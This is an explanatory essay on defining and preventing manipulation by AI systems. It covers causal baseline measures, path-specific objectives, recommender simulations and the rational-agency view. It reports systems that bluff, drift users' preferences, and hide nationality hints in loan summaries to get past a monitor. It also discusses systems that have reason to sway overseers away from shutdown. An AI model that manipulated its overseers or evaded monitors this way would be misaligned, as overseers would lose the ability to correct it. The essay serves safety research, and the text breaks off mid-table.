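# Two accounts of AI manipulation: influence measured against a baseline, and interference with rational agency

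## What the two accounts say and how to test them

Manipulation is a form of influence over what a person believes, wants or decides. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives the person relevant reasons and evidence to assess, and from coercion, which leaves the person only one acceptable option. They disagree about the exact boundaries, and AI has made this disagreement practical, because changing people's minds is part of the function of a system that advises them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulation might help AI systems evade human oversight, and it lists distinguishing harmful manipulation from legitimate influence among the field's difficulties.

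Two separate literatures have each produced an account of the border. In the baseline account, researchers in causal modelling (the mathematics of cause and effect) compare what a person believes or decides with what the same person would have believed or decided had the AI system behaved in some reference way. In the rational-agency account, philosophers ask whether the influence bypassed or subverted the person's capacity to respond to reasons. In both accounts, the target is the person being influenced, and the influencer is the person or AI system influencing them.

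### An overseer and a system that can talk

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally models a situation in which a human overseer must decide whether an AI system keeps running, and the system can talk to the overseer first. The example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot acts, the human asks for a shutdown or does not, the chatbot responds, and it then stops or carries on, with better or worse results for the human. Carey and Everitt write that the human is in control only if the system follows the instruction fully and does not "inappropriately influence" the decision behind it. Obedience is fairly easy to define, so most of the difficulty is in defining which influence is inappropriate.

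A rule that dropped the word and forbade all influence on the decision would leave the system with no permitted reply to some questions. Suppose the overseer asks whether the system passed last week's safety tests. A yes makes approval more likely, a no makes it less likely, and a refusal to answer probably makes it less likely too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that this is often what people want it for. Their example is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more. It has an incentive to change what the students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

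A harm criterion would rightly exclude the maths tutor, but it would miss manipulation that leaves its target better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend may well have done right on balance, though another way would have been better, and harm to the woman cannot explain why. Likewise, a system that frightens a tired overseer out of a mistaken shutdown has manipulated the overseer, even though it helped them.

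Carey and Everitt's theorem has the same gap. They call a human vigilant if the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping would be better than continuing. They prove that a system benefits the human on average if it obeys, keeps the human vigilant, and leaves the human able to stop it at no expected loss. But they concede that such a system might cure cancer and also manipulate the human into giving it more computing power, without violating the guarantee.

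### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal models give the baseline account a precise way to describe what would have happened. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the overseer case, one arrow runs from what the system says to what the overseer believes, another from that belief to the decision, and another from the decision to whether the system keeps running.

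*Causality*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, uses a garden to explain the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. It rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on every dry day and no others, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is off can infer with certainty that it rains that day and the grass turns green. But if someone switches the sprinkler off by hand, whatever the weather, the grass has only a 30% chance of turning green, because it now depends on rain alone. This is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off). It overrides the usual causes of one variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

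A counterfactual concerns a particular day, such as one when the sprinkler was on and the grass was green. Would the grass have been green that day with the sprinkler off? The day was dry, since the sprinkler was on, so the probability is zero rather than the 30% that applies to a day picked at random.

To work out such answers, modellers draw the graph twice, once for the actual world and once for the hypothetical one, with the same background conditions in both. These conditions include the weather in the garden example, and the overseer's temperament, prior knowledge and whatever else happened that morning in the other. The two copies differ only from the system's output onward.

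### The baseline account and its two versions

Write π for the system's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. Write π₀ for the reference policy, and B for whatever state of the target matters, such as a belief or a decision. The baseline account measures influence as

influence(π) = d( P(B | do(π)), P(B | do(π₀)) )

Here P(B | do(π)) is the probability distribution of B when the system follows π, and d is a distance between distributions that is zero when the two are identical.

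Suppose the overseer approves continued operation with probability 70% after talking to the system, and with probability 40% under the null policy, in which the system does nothing. Total variation, one standard distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of approval and non-approval: ½(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|) = 0.3.

That 0.3 describes a population, and different effects on individuals can produce it. Among 100 such overseers, the system may have turned 30 refusals into approvals and affected nobody else. Or it may have turned 60 refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals, which changes 90 decisions but still raises approvals from 40 to 70. The influence on a single overseer leaves a counterfactual trace if the actual decision differs from the one that overseer would have made under the reference policy. The overseers whose decisions differ in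 this way can't be identified from the overall percentages.

The number also depends on the reference policy. If the reference is a one-page summary of test results instead of silence, and 65% of overseers would approve under it, the same conversation scores 0.05. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023), call the comparison with doing nothing, or with some safe baseline action, a natural suggestion, but treat the rigorous measurement of impact as an open question. Carroll, Chan and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the choice of baseline hides a value judgement because whoever picks it has already decided which changes in people count as normal. For example, a designer would choose the summary of test results because it seems fair to show an overseer, and that judgement about fairness comes from the designer, not the formula.

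Designers can use the comparison in two ways, and the choice matters in nearly every case. The effect version penalises the system for any difference from the baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this for systems that choose what users see online. In the overseer case, suppose the system earns 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it does not, minus λ times the distance from the baseline, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Talking to the overseer is then worth 0.7 − 0.3λ on average, and silence is worth 0.4, so the system does better by talking if λ is below 1 and by keeping quiet if λ is above 1.

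Ward and colleagues see two problems here. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's state, because its reward depends on that state. Worse, it now also has an incentive to hold the overseer at the baseline. Suppose the system's useful work, which the null policy would leave undone, raises approval to 55% without any talking. With λ = 2, the system scores 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 if it leaves approval there, and 0.40 if it talks the overseer back down to 40%. The penalty therefore rewards the system for interfering with an opinion that the overseer formed on good grounds.

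The incentive version lets the difference occur but stops the system from gaining by it. The designer calculates the reward as though the overseer had decided as under the reference policy. The system then earns 0.4 from the decision whatever it says, so it gains nothing by pushing approval up or down. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this into a general training method that rewards a system only for effects that do not run through a protected part of the world. They stress that removing the incentive to control something differs from trying not to influence it or trying to keep it constant. The overseer's approval may still rise to 70% as a by-product of other things the system does. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the same distinction more formally, separating an incentive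 to control a variable from influence that is a predictable side effect of optimal behaviour. The slides for *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrast trying to avoid change with not trying to change.

Carey and Everitt observe that indifference methods, which remove a system's incentive to influence an instruction, do not give it any incentive to inform the human properly. If a system detects a fault in itself and receives the same reward whether or not the overseer learns of it, the reward gives it no reason to report the fault.

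### The rational-agency account

On the rational-agency account, influence is manipulation when it bypasses or subverts the target's capacity to respond to reasons. Influence bypasses this capacity if it works without the target's reasoning, and subverts it if it uses that reasoning but makes it work badly. Rational persuasion is different because it gives the target relevant material to reason about. Coercion is also different, because it narrows the target's options but leaves the capacity intact.

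Philosophers have long argued over how to define "bypass" and "subvert", and some cases, such as guilt trips and nagging, do not fit the usual definitions well. AI researchers still use the account. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with persuasion that succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar contrast between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and tactics that get around deliberation.

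Three systems could each raise an overseer's approval from 40% to 70% in different ways. One shows the overseer accurate test logs, another invents a story about patients who will suffer if it goes offline, and the last threatens to publish the overseer's private messages. With silence as the reference, all three score 0.3 on the baseline account, because the formula includes the overseer's final state but not how it came about. On the rational-agency account, the logs are persuasion, the story is manipulation and the threat is coercion. However, applying this account requires finding out how the overseer reasoned, which is much harder than counting approvals.

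The two accounts are related. Ward and colleagues start from a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and in the discussion under the post, Everitt explains "covert" as roughly bypassing rational deliberation. The incentive version addresses the intentional part. If the system does not intend to change the target's state, its influence is not manipulation under this definition, however covert it is.

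### Scoring the accounts on cases

A fair way to compare the accounts is to apply each to a case on which informed judgement is fairly firm and check whether its classification matches that judgement. An account produces a false positive when it classes legitimate influence as manipulation, and a false negative when it classes manipulation as legitimate.

For this, each account needs a criterion for whether an influence is manipulation. In the effect version, influence counts as manipulation when its distance from the baseline exceeds some tolerance. In the incentive version, it counts when the system has a control incentive over the target's state, meaning that the system can gain reward by changing that state. This criterion stretches the incentive version somewhat, since Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system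 may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system with random initial settings could, with tiny probability, be extremely good at manipulation.

People disagree about some of the judgements used to test the accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that are commonly called manipulative, but acknowledges that not everyone will accept all ten. Making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. Philosophers also disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by mentioning a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% fatality rate, to steer them towards an operation. And a well-supported theory of manipulation, if anyone had one, might lead people to revise some of their judgements. The firmer the judgement, then, the more a conflict with it counts against an account. A conflict over fabricated test results, which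 is about as firm a case as there is, should count far more than one over the surgeon's wording.

The two accounts may also answer different questions. A philosopher wants to define manipulation, and a single clear false positive is a counterexample to a definition. Farquhar and colleagues want an objective for training a system, not a definition, so for them a false positive is a drawback to weigh against the protection the objective provides. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues knowingly accept false positives by penalising any shift in preferences that nobody has listed as safe, even if it is harmless. False negatives are probably the more serious failure in training. As Everitt remarks of recommender systems, a system can learn covert means without being optimised for them if its objective does nothing to discourage them, since they may be the easiest path to reward.

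## A recommender trained not to gain from changing its users

A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees online, usually earns its reward from clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways for such a system to get more clicks. It can get better at predicting what its users like, or change the users to make them easier to predict. Its designers want better predictions, but the system gets the same reward for a click either way.

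A reader's comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a system that chooses five posts in advance and offers them one at a time. At each offer, the user either clicks or leaves the site. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. They click on the first panda post with probability only 40%, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas, but only because the first panda post changes the user's opinion.

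Few people would mind if a recommender changed its users' interest in pandas, but the same arithmetic applies to their political views. Farquhar and colleagues designed their training method for cases where a recommender can gain by changing its users, and their work gives the fullest statement of the incentive version of the baseline account.

### Delicate state and the assumption of stability

Farquhar and colleagues split the world the system acts on into a robust part, for which designers can write a sensible reward, and a delicate part. A state is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm).

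They list five sources of subtlety. There may be no acceptable ranking of the possible states, as with a user's political views. There may be a ranking that the designers can't be trusted to write down. The reward may be unenforceable, because if the delicate state is the reward mechanism itself, a system that has altered the mechanism may no longer be penalized for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, since moving a share price on purpose can be market manipulation. Or the designers may want a division of roles, as when judges are expected to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't help in any of these cases. The reward in the panda example counts only clicks, and the system still gains from changing the user's opinion.

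The method also needs the delicate state to be stable, meaning that unmotivated influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also compare it to a project on a website that makes people type its name before deleting it, which prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop a malicious user.

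They hypothesize that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced by others in many different directions. A single example of ordinary behaviour leading to a bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a state is stable.

### Finding a control incentive in a graph

A designer has to find an incentive before removing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find incentives. These are causal graphs with three kinds of node: decisions, which the system makes; utilities, which it is trained to maximise; and everything else. In the panda case, the choice of posts is the decision and the number of clicks is the utility. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, and another path runs from posts through the user's opinions to clicks.

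A system has a control incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[ U with X as it would be under action d ] ≠ E[ U ]

Here E is the expected value, U is the total utility, and d is some action the system could have taken. The left side changes X to the value it would have had under d but keeps the system's actual action. If that changes the expected utility, controlling X has value for the system. In the example, the optimal policy shows five panda posts, for an expected total of 2 clicks. If the user instead had the opinions that cat posts would have produced, but the system still showed pandas, each post would get a click with probability 40%, and the expected total would be 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66. Since 0.66 is not 2, the system has a control incentive over the user's opinions.

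Designers rarely have such exact numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove that they often don't need them. A graph allows a control incentive over X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through X. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but they aren't on such a path because the system can't change them.

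Everitt and colleagues then redesign the recommender by removing the path. The new system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. It still has a control incentive over predicted clicks, so it still tries to find posts the user would like. The model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it alone. The commenter who devised the panda example objects that learning from only one post per user would leave far less data to train on, and adds that a person's opinions are very hard to model accurately from their clicks alone, so a real platform has to pool clicks from many users.

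The graphical test cannot measure how strong an incentive is. It also does not account for side effects, even when every optimal policy changes X in the same direction.

### From the total effect to the path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn this redesign into a general rule for training. The designer first picks a default action a₀, which serves as the reference policy for a single decision. For the recommender it could be showing nothing. The next step is to compute Z(a₀), the delicate state as it would have developed after the default action, under the same background conditions as in the actual case. Each candidate action a then receives the score

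score(a) = U(a, Z(a₀))

The robust part of the world responds to action a as it really would, but the delicate state takes the value it would have had under a₀. Training favours the action with the highest score.

The formula comes from splitting the total effect of an action in two. Compared with the default, action a changes the reward by U(a, Z(a)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀)), which equals

[ U(a, Z(a)) − U(a, Z(a₀)) ] + [ U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀, Z(a₀)) ]

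The first bracket is the action's gain from changing the person. The second is the path-specific effect, the gain through all other routes. The method keeps only the second. The term U(a₀, Z(a₀)) is the same for every candidate action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action ranks highest, and the remaining term is the score.

In the panda example, showing nothing earns no clicks, so the default is worth 0. Five panda posts have a total effect of 2, of which 1.34 comes from changing the user and 0.66 from everything else. Five cat posts have a total effect of 0.97, none of which comes from changing the user. Pandas therefore score higher under ordinary training, by 2 to 0.97, while cats score higher under the path-specific objective, by 0.97 to 0.66.

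In longer tasks, the designer fills in the later actions the system currently expects to take, so that each choice becomes a single decision. The graph used for training has no arrows into the later delicate state from the system's actions or from the robust state. This means no path leads from an action through the delicate state to the reward, so the graphical test finds no control incentive. The influences those arrows would represent still exist in the real world, where what the system shows people affects their opinions.

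The idea is older than this formula. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a suggestion by Chris Olah and tried it on a system with a shutdown button. The system can shut down, press the button itself and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which people press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button has not been pressed, the system earns one point per paperclip. If the button has been pressed, it earns 10 points for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button itself before shutting down, and 0 for having made paperclips.

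Taylor's rule compares actions while holding the button's state fixed, but it takes that state from the system's own behaviour, so the rule is circular. If the system shuts down, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would have done better to make paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and it would have done better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal probability. The system then leaves the button alone, as intended, but works only half the time. Choosing the default state in advance avoids the circularity. Farquhar and colleagues require this anyway, because the standard convergence guarantees for training don't hold if the imputed state depends on the current policy.

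A commenter on Taylor's post raises another problem. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press the button, and the system sees the result before acting. Under Taylor's rule, the system ignores the coin, because the rule draws the button's state independently of what the system has seen. Farquhar and colleagues' formula keeps the background conditions the same in both worlds, so the system can still use the coin to predict whether the button will be pressed.

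### Three ways to set the baseline

The formula works with any default action, but some defaults give more useful comparisons. The designer also has to estimate what would have followed from the default. Farquhar and colleagues propose three approaches.

| Baseline | State used in scoring | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The state that would have developed under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
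| State | The result of a rule for how the state usually changes | Knowledge of its usual course |
| Fixed state | An earlier or current value, held constant | A record of that value and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics for designers who can't simulate enough. Ordinary training fits the same scheme if the imputed state is the one the system's own policy actually produces. With any baseline, the imputed state must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the control incentive returns.

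The choice of baseline matters most over long periods. If the baseline is fixed on the day a user joins as a teenager, the recommender would still serve their teenage tastes when they are thirty. A policy baseline allows tastes to change as the user grows up, but the designer has to decide what the user would have watched and read in the meantime. That decision is the value judgement Carroll, Chan and colleagues complained of.

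### Why experiments cannot measure the score

Experiments can in principle identify the path-specific effect over a single time step. To identify it over several steps, the designer must add assumptions, because some variables may lie on both a route the designer keeps and a route the designer cuts.

Suppose a first post persuades a user to stay on the site. The objective should count the extra clicks that come directly from staying. But staying also exposes the user to more posts, which change the user's opinions, and the objective should ignore that change. To score the first post, the designer would need to know how much a user who stayed would click if they held the opinions they would have formed by leaving. No experiment can make the same person both stay and leave. Showing the post to half of a large group gives the average result for each half, but not how the two outcomes are related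 in a single person.

Farquhar and colleagues say that this gap would close if we assume counterfactual independence, which means roughly that the random influences in the two worlds are unrelated. They say designers can build this assumption into a simulation. Milder assumptions may give upper and lower bounds. They add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as no path leads from the action to the imputed state.

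Armstrong and Gorman doubt that this helps much when the system has to learn its model of the world from data. They consider a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, so that the player loses, blames the loss on the opponent's weapon and buys one like it. Suppose a designer scores each match as though the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. This method works if the weapons are a plain longsword and a flashier sword that is equally good. The player learns the same skills from either match, and only the ranking differs. With the original ranking restored, the player would buy the cheaper sword.

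If the expensive weapon is a mace, however, the player who faces it also starts learning how to fight with one. The system never observes a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking, so its data fit a model in which the ranking drives purchases and a model in which the skill does equally well. Under the second model, restoring the original ranking makes no difference, and the system keeps promoting the mace. The researchers behind the control incentive replied in the comments that the absence of an incentive had never implied safety from influence, and that they had added "instrumental" to its name partly to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than that, because the system can learn to behave just as it would if it were manipulating the player on purpose. This seems right to me in the case described, because the system behaves the same way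 even after the motive is removed from the diagram.

### The ice-cream and the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way round is so slow that the ice-cream melts, leaving a reward of 1. The short way would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which clears the path but brings no reward in itself.

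An agent that maximises its reward barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent's objective treats the person's position as delicate and imputes the position the person has at the moment of choice. While the person is on the path, the agent scores every plan as though the person will stay there. Under that assumption, barging can't open the short way, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues also compute a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. On that measure the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1, although the path-specific agent's objective doesn't include the penalty.

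They then give the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. After an accident, the person's current position is the river, so the short way scores 10 and the agent takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43, and its average corrected reward is 0.9. An agent that refused the short way even after an accident would get a lower average corrected reward.

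Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, since the agent responds to the world as it finds it. It is less comfortable when the agent is responding to people's minds. Although its objective gives it no reason to make users anxious, a recommender could exploit anxiety they already have, including anxiety it caused by accident, because that anxiety is now part of the baseline.

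### The recommender simulation

The larger test uses a simulated platform that Krueger and colleagues built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a sample of users arrives, a neural network picks an article for each, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on their interest in that type of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become more interested in the type of article they have just seen.

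Each network learns only to predict the next click, which by itself gives it no way to plan a change in its users. But the networks train as a population, and every 10 steps copies of the best performers replace the worst. A network whose users have become predictable tends to score well and get copied, whether or not it planned that change.

Krueger and colleagues first demonstrated this effect of selection in a simpler game. A learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so that by cooperating it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate. Learners did defect under ordinary training, but they often learned to cooperate under population training. On the simulated platform, population training made users' interests drift faster and further, though only among networks that predicted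 more than 60% of clicks correctly.

Their remedy, context swapping, moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. It worked well in the simple game but poorly on the platform. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the poor result to the copies drifting apart after the start and never realigning with the situation at each new decision. They add that swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because learners eventually return to environments they have used before.

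Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they held that a platform may earn loyalty through good service. They changed the selection step so that a network's survival depended on the clicks it would have received from users with the imputed interests. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and tried all three baselines. The policy baseline used interests as they would have developed under random recommendations, the state baseline assumed that each user's interest in their favourite topic grew a little at every step, and the fixed baseline used the interests each user started with.

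All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and the drift then exceeded that under the other methods.

But the drift continued under every method. Even recommending articles at random caused some, because users in this simulation always grow more interested in what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more, because they repeatedly show a user the same topic. So users' interests are unstable in the sense defined earlier, and the assumption that would make the method safe fails in the simulation Farquhar and colleagues chose to test it.

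### Removing a motive without defining manipulation

If influence counts as manipulation when the system has a control incentive over the target's state, the ordinary recommender manipulates its users. The path-specific and random recommenders do not, although the users of all three change. This follows from the design, since Farquhar and colleagues describe their agent as not intending to affect the delicate state but offer no limit on how much it may affect it unintentionally.

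The rational-agency account classifies the same recommenders differently. Krueger and colleagues based their model of how interest grows on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a fake news story as more accurate after they have seen it. This effect bypasses the user's reasoning under every policy, so even the random recommender manipulates, unless the account also requires an intention. I doubt many people would call a random shuffle of articles manipulative, so the incentive version does better here.

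The incentive version does worse in a case that Farquhar and colleagues raise. Suppose the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A path-specific recommender gains nothing from the radicalisation, but it still shows the content because it is interesting, and the user is radicalised. If the content works by getting around the user's judgement, the incentive version produces a false negative, and the harm may be as large as a deliberate manipulator would cause. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects incentivised side effects and leave them to future work.

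Krueger and colleagues usually prefer this permissiveness to an incentive to preserve people's preferences, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change what people want.

A lot also depends on where the designers draw the line between delicate and robust, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Their own choice to treat loyalty as robust is open to question, because a platform can also increase visits by being hard to stop using, and the method would not remove the incentive to do so.

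### Tests and criticisms since 2022

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The player either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees the move wants to attack only if the player is weak. With ordinary training, the player learns to always defend, which is a bluff when it is weak. The path-specific objective excludes the move's effect on the opponent's decision, leaving only a small direct reward for the move that suits the player's real strength. Trained this way, the player becomes honest.

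In the second game the player knows a number and reports it to someone who must bet on it, and all the player's reward comes through that bet. Removing that path makes every report equally good, so the player learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a shield, a check that rejects deceptive policies during training. It kept the honest reports in this game and blocked the false ones, but it needs a safe policy to start from and has to examine every possible situation, which is feasible only in games this small. A path-specific objective can't separate an honest report from a lie when both reach the listener by the same route, which is a serious problem for a system whose job is to teach.

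Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied the control-incentive criterion to language models. Their method trains a model to maximise, at each step, only the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. They prove that a model trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality failed to catch this. Under the new method, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

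The hints came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of running a frozen copy of the decision-maker on the summary. The model could influence that result through the summary, so it had an incentive to do so. The 2022 rule about baselines is meant to prevent this failure, in which the value used in scoring still depends on the action.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues state that a model trained this way keeps an incentive to manipulate the source of the forecast, for example by making a human rater believe that a step will turn out well. The training also still rewards flattery within a single answer. For the overseer in the earlier example, who has to decide whether a system keeps running, the incentive to manipulate the source of the forecast matters most. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that almost any goal a capable system treats as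 settled gives it a reason to make a human override less likely. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing the people who can override the system, but not influencing them, since influence need not harm anyone.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They class the 2022 method with objectives that judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it. They think that using such an objective means giving up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, and that it can still reward bad influence.

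One of their examples is clickbait, which brings clicks now but later erodes users' trust in the platform. An ordinary recommender that plans far enough ahead avoids clickbait because the loss of trust eventually lowers its reward. If trust is part of the delicate state, a path-specific recommender scores every headline on an imputed user who has never been disappointed, so clickbait always scores well. Removing the incentive to change users therefore also removes the incentive to avoid damaging them. Designers could count trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty, but the recommender would then have a reason to influence trust in whatever way raises its reward.

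Their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man who longs to be a poet but does nothing to become one. His AI assistant could encourage him, but he would hate the life once he lived it. An assistant that scores its actions by the preferences he would have had without it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because without it he would still long to be a poet. Under the graphical test, the assistant has no control incentive over his preferences, because it gains from the poetry and not from the change in what he wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define an incentive by its effect instead. They say a system has an incentive to influence preferences if every optimal policy makes them develop differently from how they would have developed under the null policy. The assistant meets this definition because acting optimally means making him a poet, which turns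 him against poetry.

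## Recommenders judged by how far users' preferences move

The effect version of the baseline account limits how much a recommender changes its users by measuring the change and penalizing the system for it. Removing the recommender's incentive to change them sets no such limit. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues worked out the fullest example of the effect version in 2022. Before releasing a new recommender, a platform would forecast how it will change users' preferences, decide which changes are acceptable, and train the recommender to avoid the rest.

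### Forecasting a change in preferences

A platform can't observe its users' preferences, only which items it offered and which ones they picked. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore assume a known choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on a list. They write the user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x. The dot product x·u is the item's value to the user, and users are more likely to pick items with higher values.

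They then train a neural network on the old records. The network estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history, and the choice model uses that estimate to predict a pick. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions better match the real picks. The trained network can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that has never run. The new recommender offers a list, the simulation draws a pick and adds it to the history, and the cycle repeats. The forecast is the average over many runs.

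The penalty also requires an estimate of what the user would want now if a different recommender had served them from the start. Another network infers the user's probable initial preferences from their later choices, and the simulation then runs forward from those preferences under the other recommender.

### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list two preference changes that they somewhat trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat anything far from these as suspect. They don't try to define a bad change. The first safe shift is no change at all. The second is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be the change a user would undergo with access to all content and the capacity to take it in. Nobody has data on such users, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the change under a random recommender, which at least doesn't steer anyone.

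The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

Here xₜ is what the user picks at step t under the recommender being evaluated, uₜ is the user's actual preferences, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The formula takes the value of the picks under the user's actual preferences and subtracts their value under the safe-shift preferences.

In the simulations, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's preference from 130° to 270° and now shows items at 270°. Each item the user picks is worth 1 under the present preference and cos 140° ≈ −0.77 under the original one, so the distance grows by 1.77 at every step.

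Unlike an ordinary distance, D is negative when the picks would have suited the other self better, and it excludes any change in taste for things outside the picks. A user who watches only cooking videos could lose all interest in music without adding anything to D.

Subtracting ν₁ times the distance from the initial preferences u₀, and ν₂ times the distance from the natural ones uʳⁿᵈ, turns the reward at each step into

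(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u + ν₁ x·u₀ + ν₂ x·uʳⁿᵈ

The experiments weight the three terms equally. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to 1, the user's actual preferences would drop out, and the score would be much like the path-specific one, which is also based on preferences the user would have had. But x is still what the real user picks, so the system gains by keeping users close to the baseline. Ward and colleagues raised this problem, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues concede it for the initial state.

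### What the simulations found

The simulated users' preferences start clustered around 130°. Users choose less randomly when their preferences lie near 80°, and least randomly near 270°. Predictable users are easier to please, so a recommender that plans ahead can do better by moving their preferences to 270°. Preferences also drift without any steering, because users gradually adopt ones that they expect their feed to satisfy.

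The comparison covers long-horizon recommenders, which are trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction, and short-sighted ones, which optimise only the next recommendation.

| Recommender | Value to actual preferences (engagement) | Value to initial preferences | Value to natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
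| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region of the circle, where users chose items that had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. Its distance was 7.57 from the initial preferences and 8.58 from the natural ones. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction but less far, with distances of about 3.7 on both measures. The penalised long-horizon recommender scored −0.93 and 0.71 on these measures.

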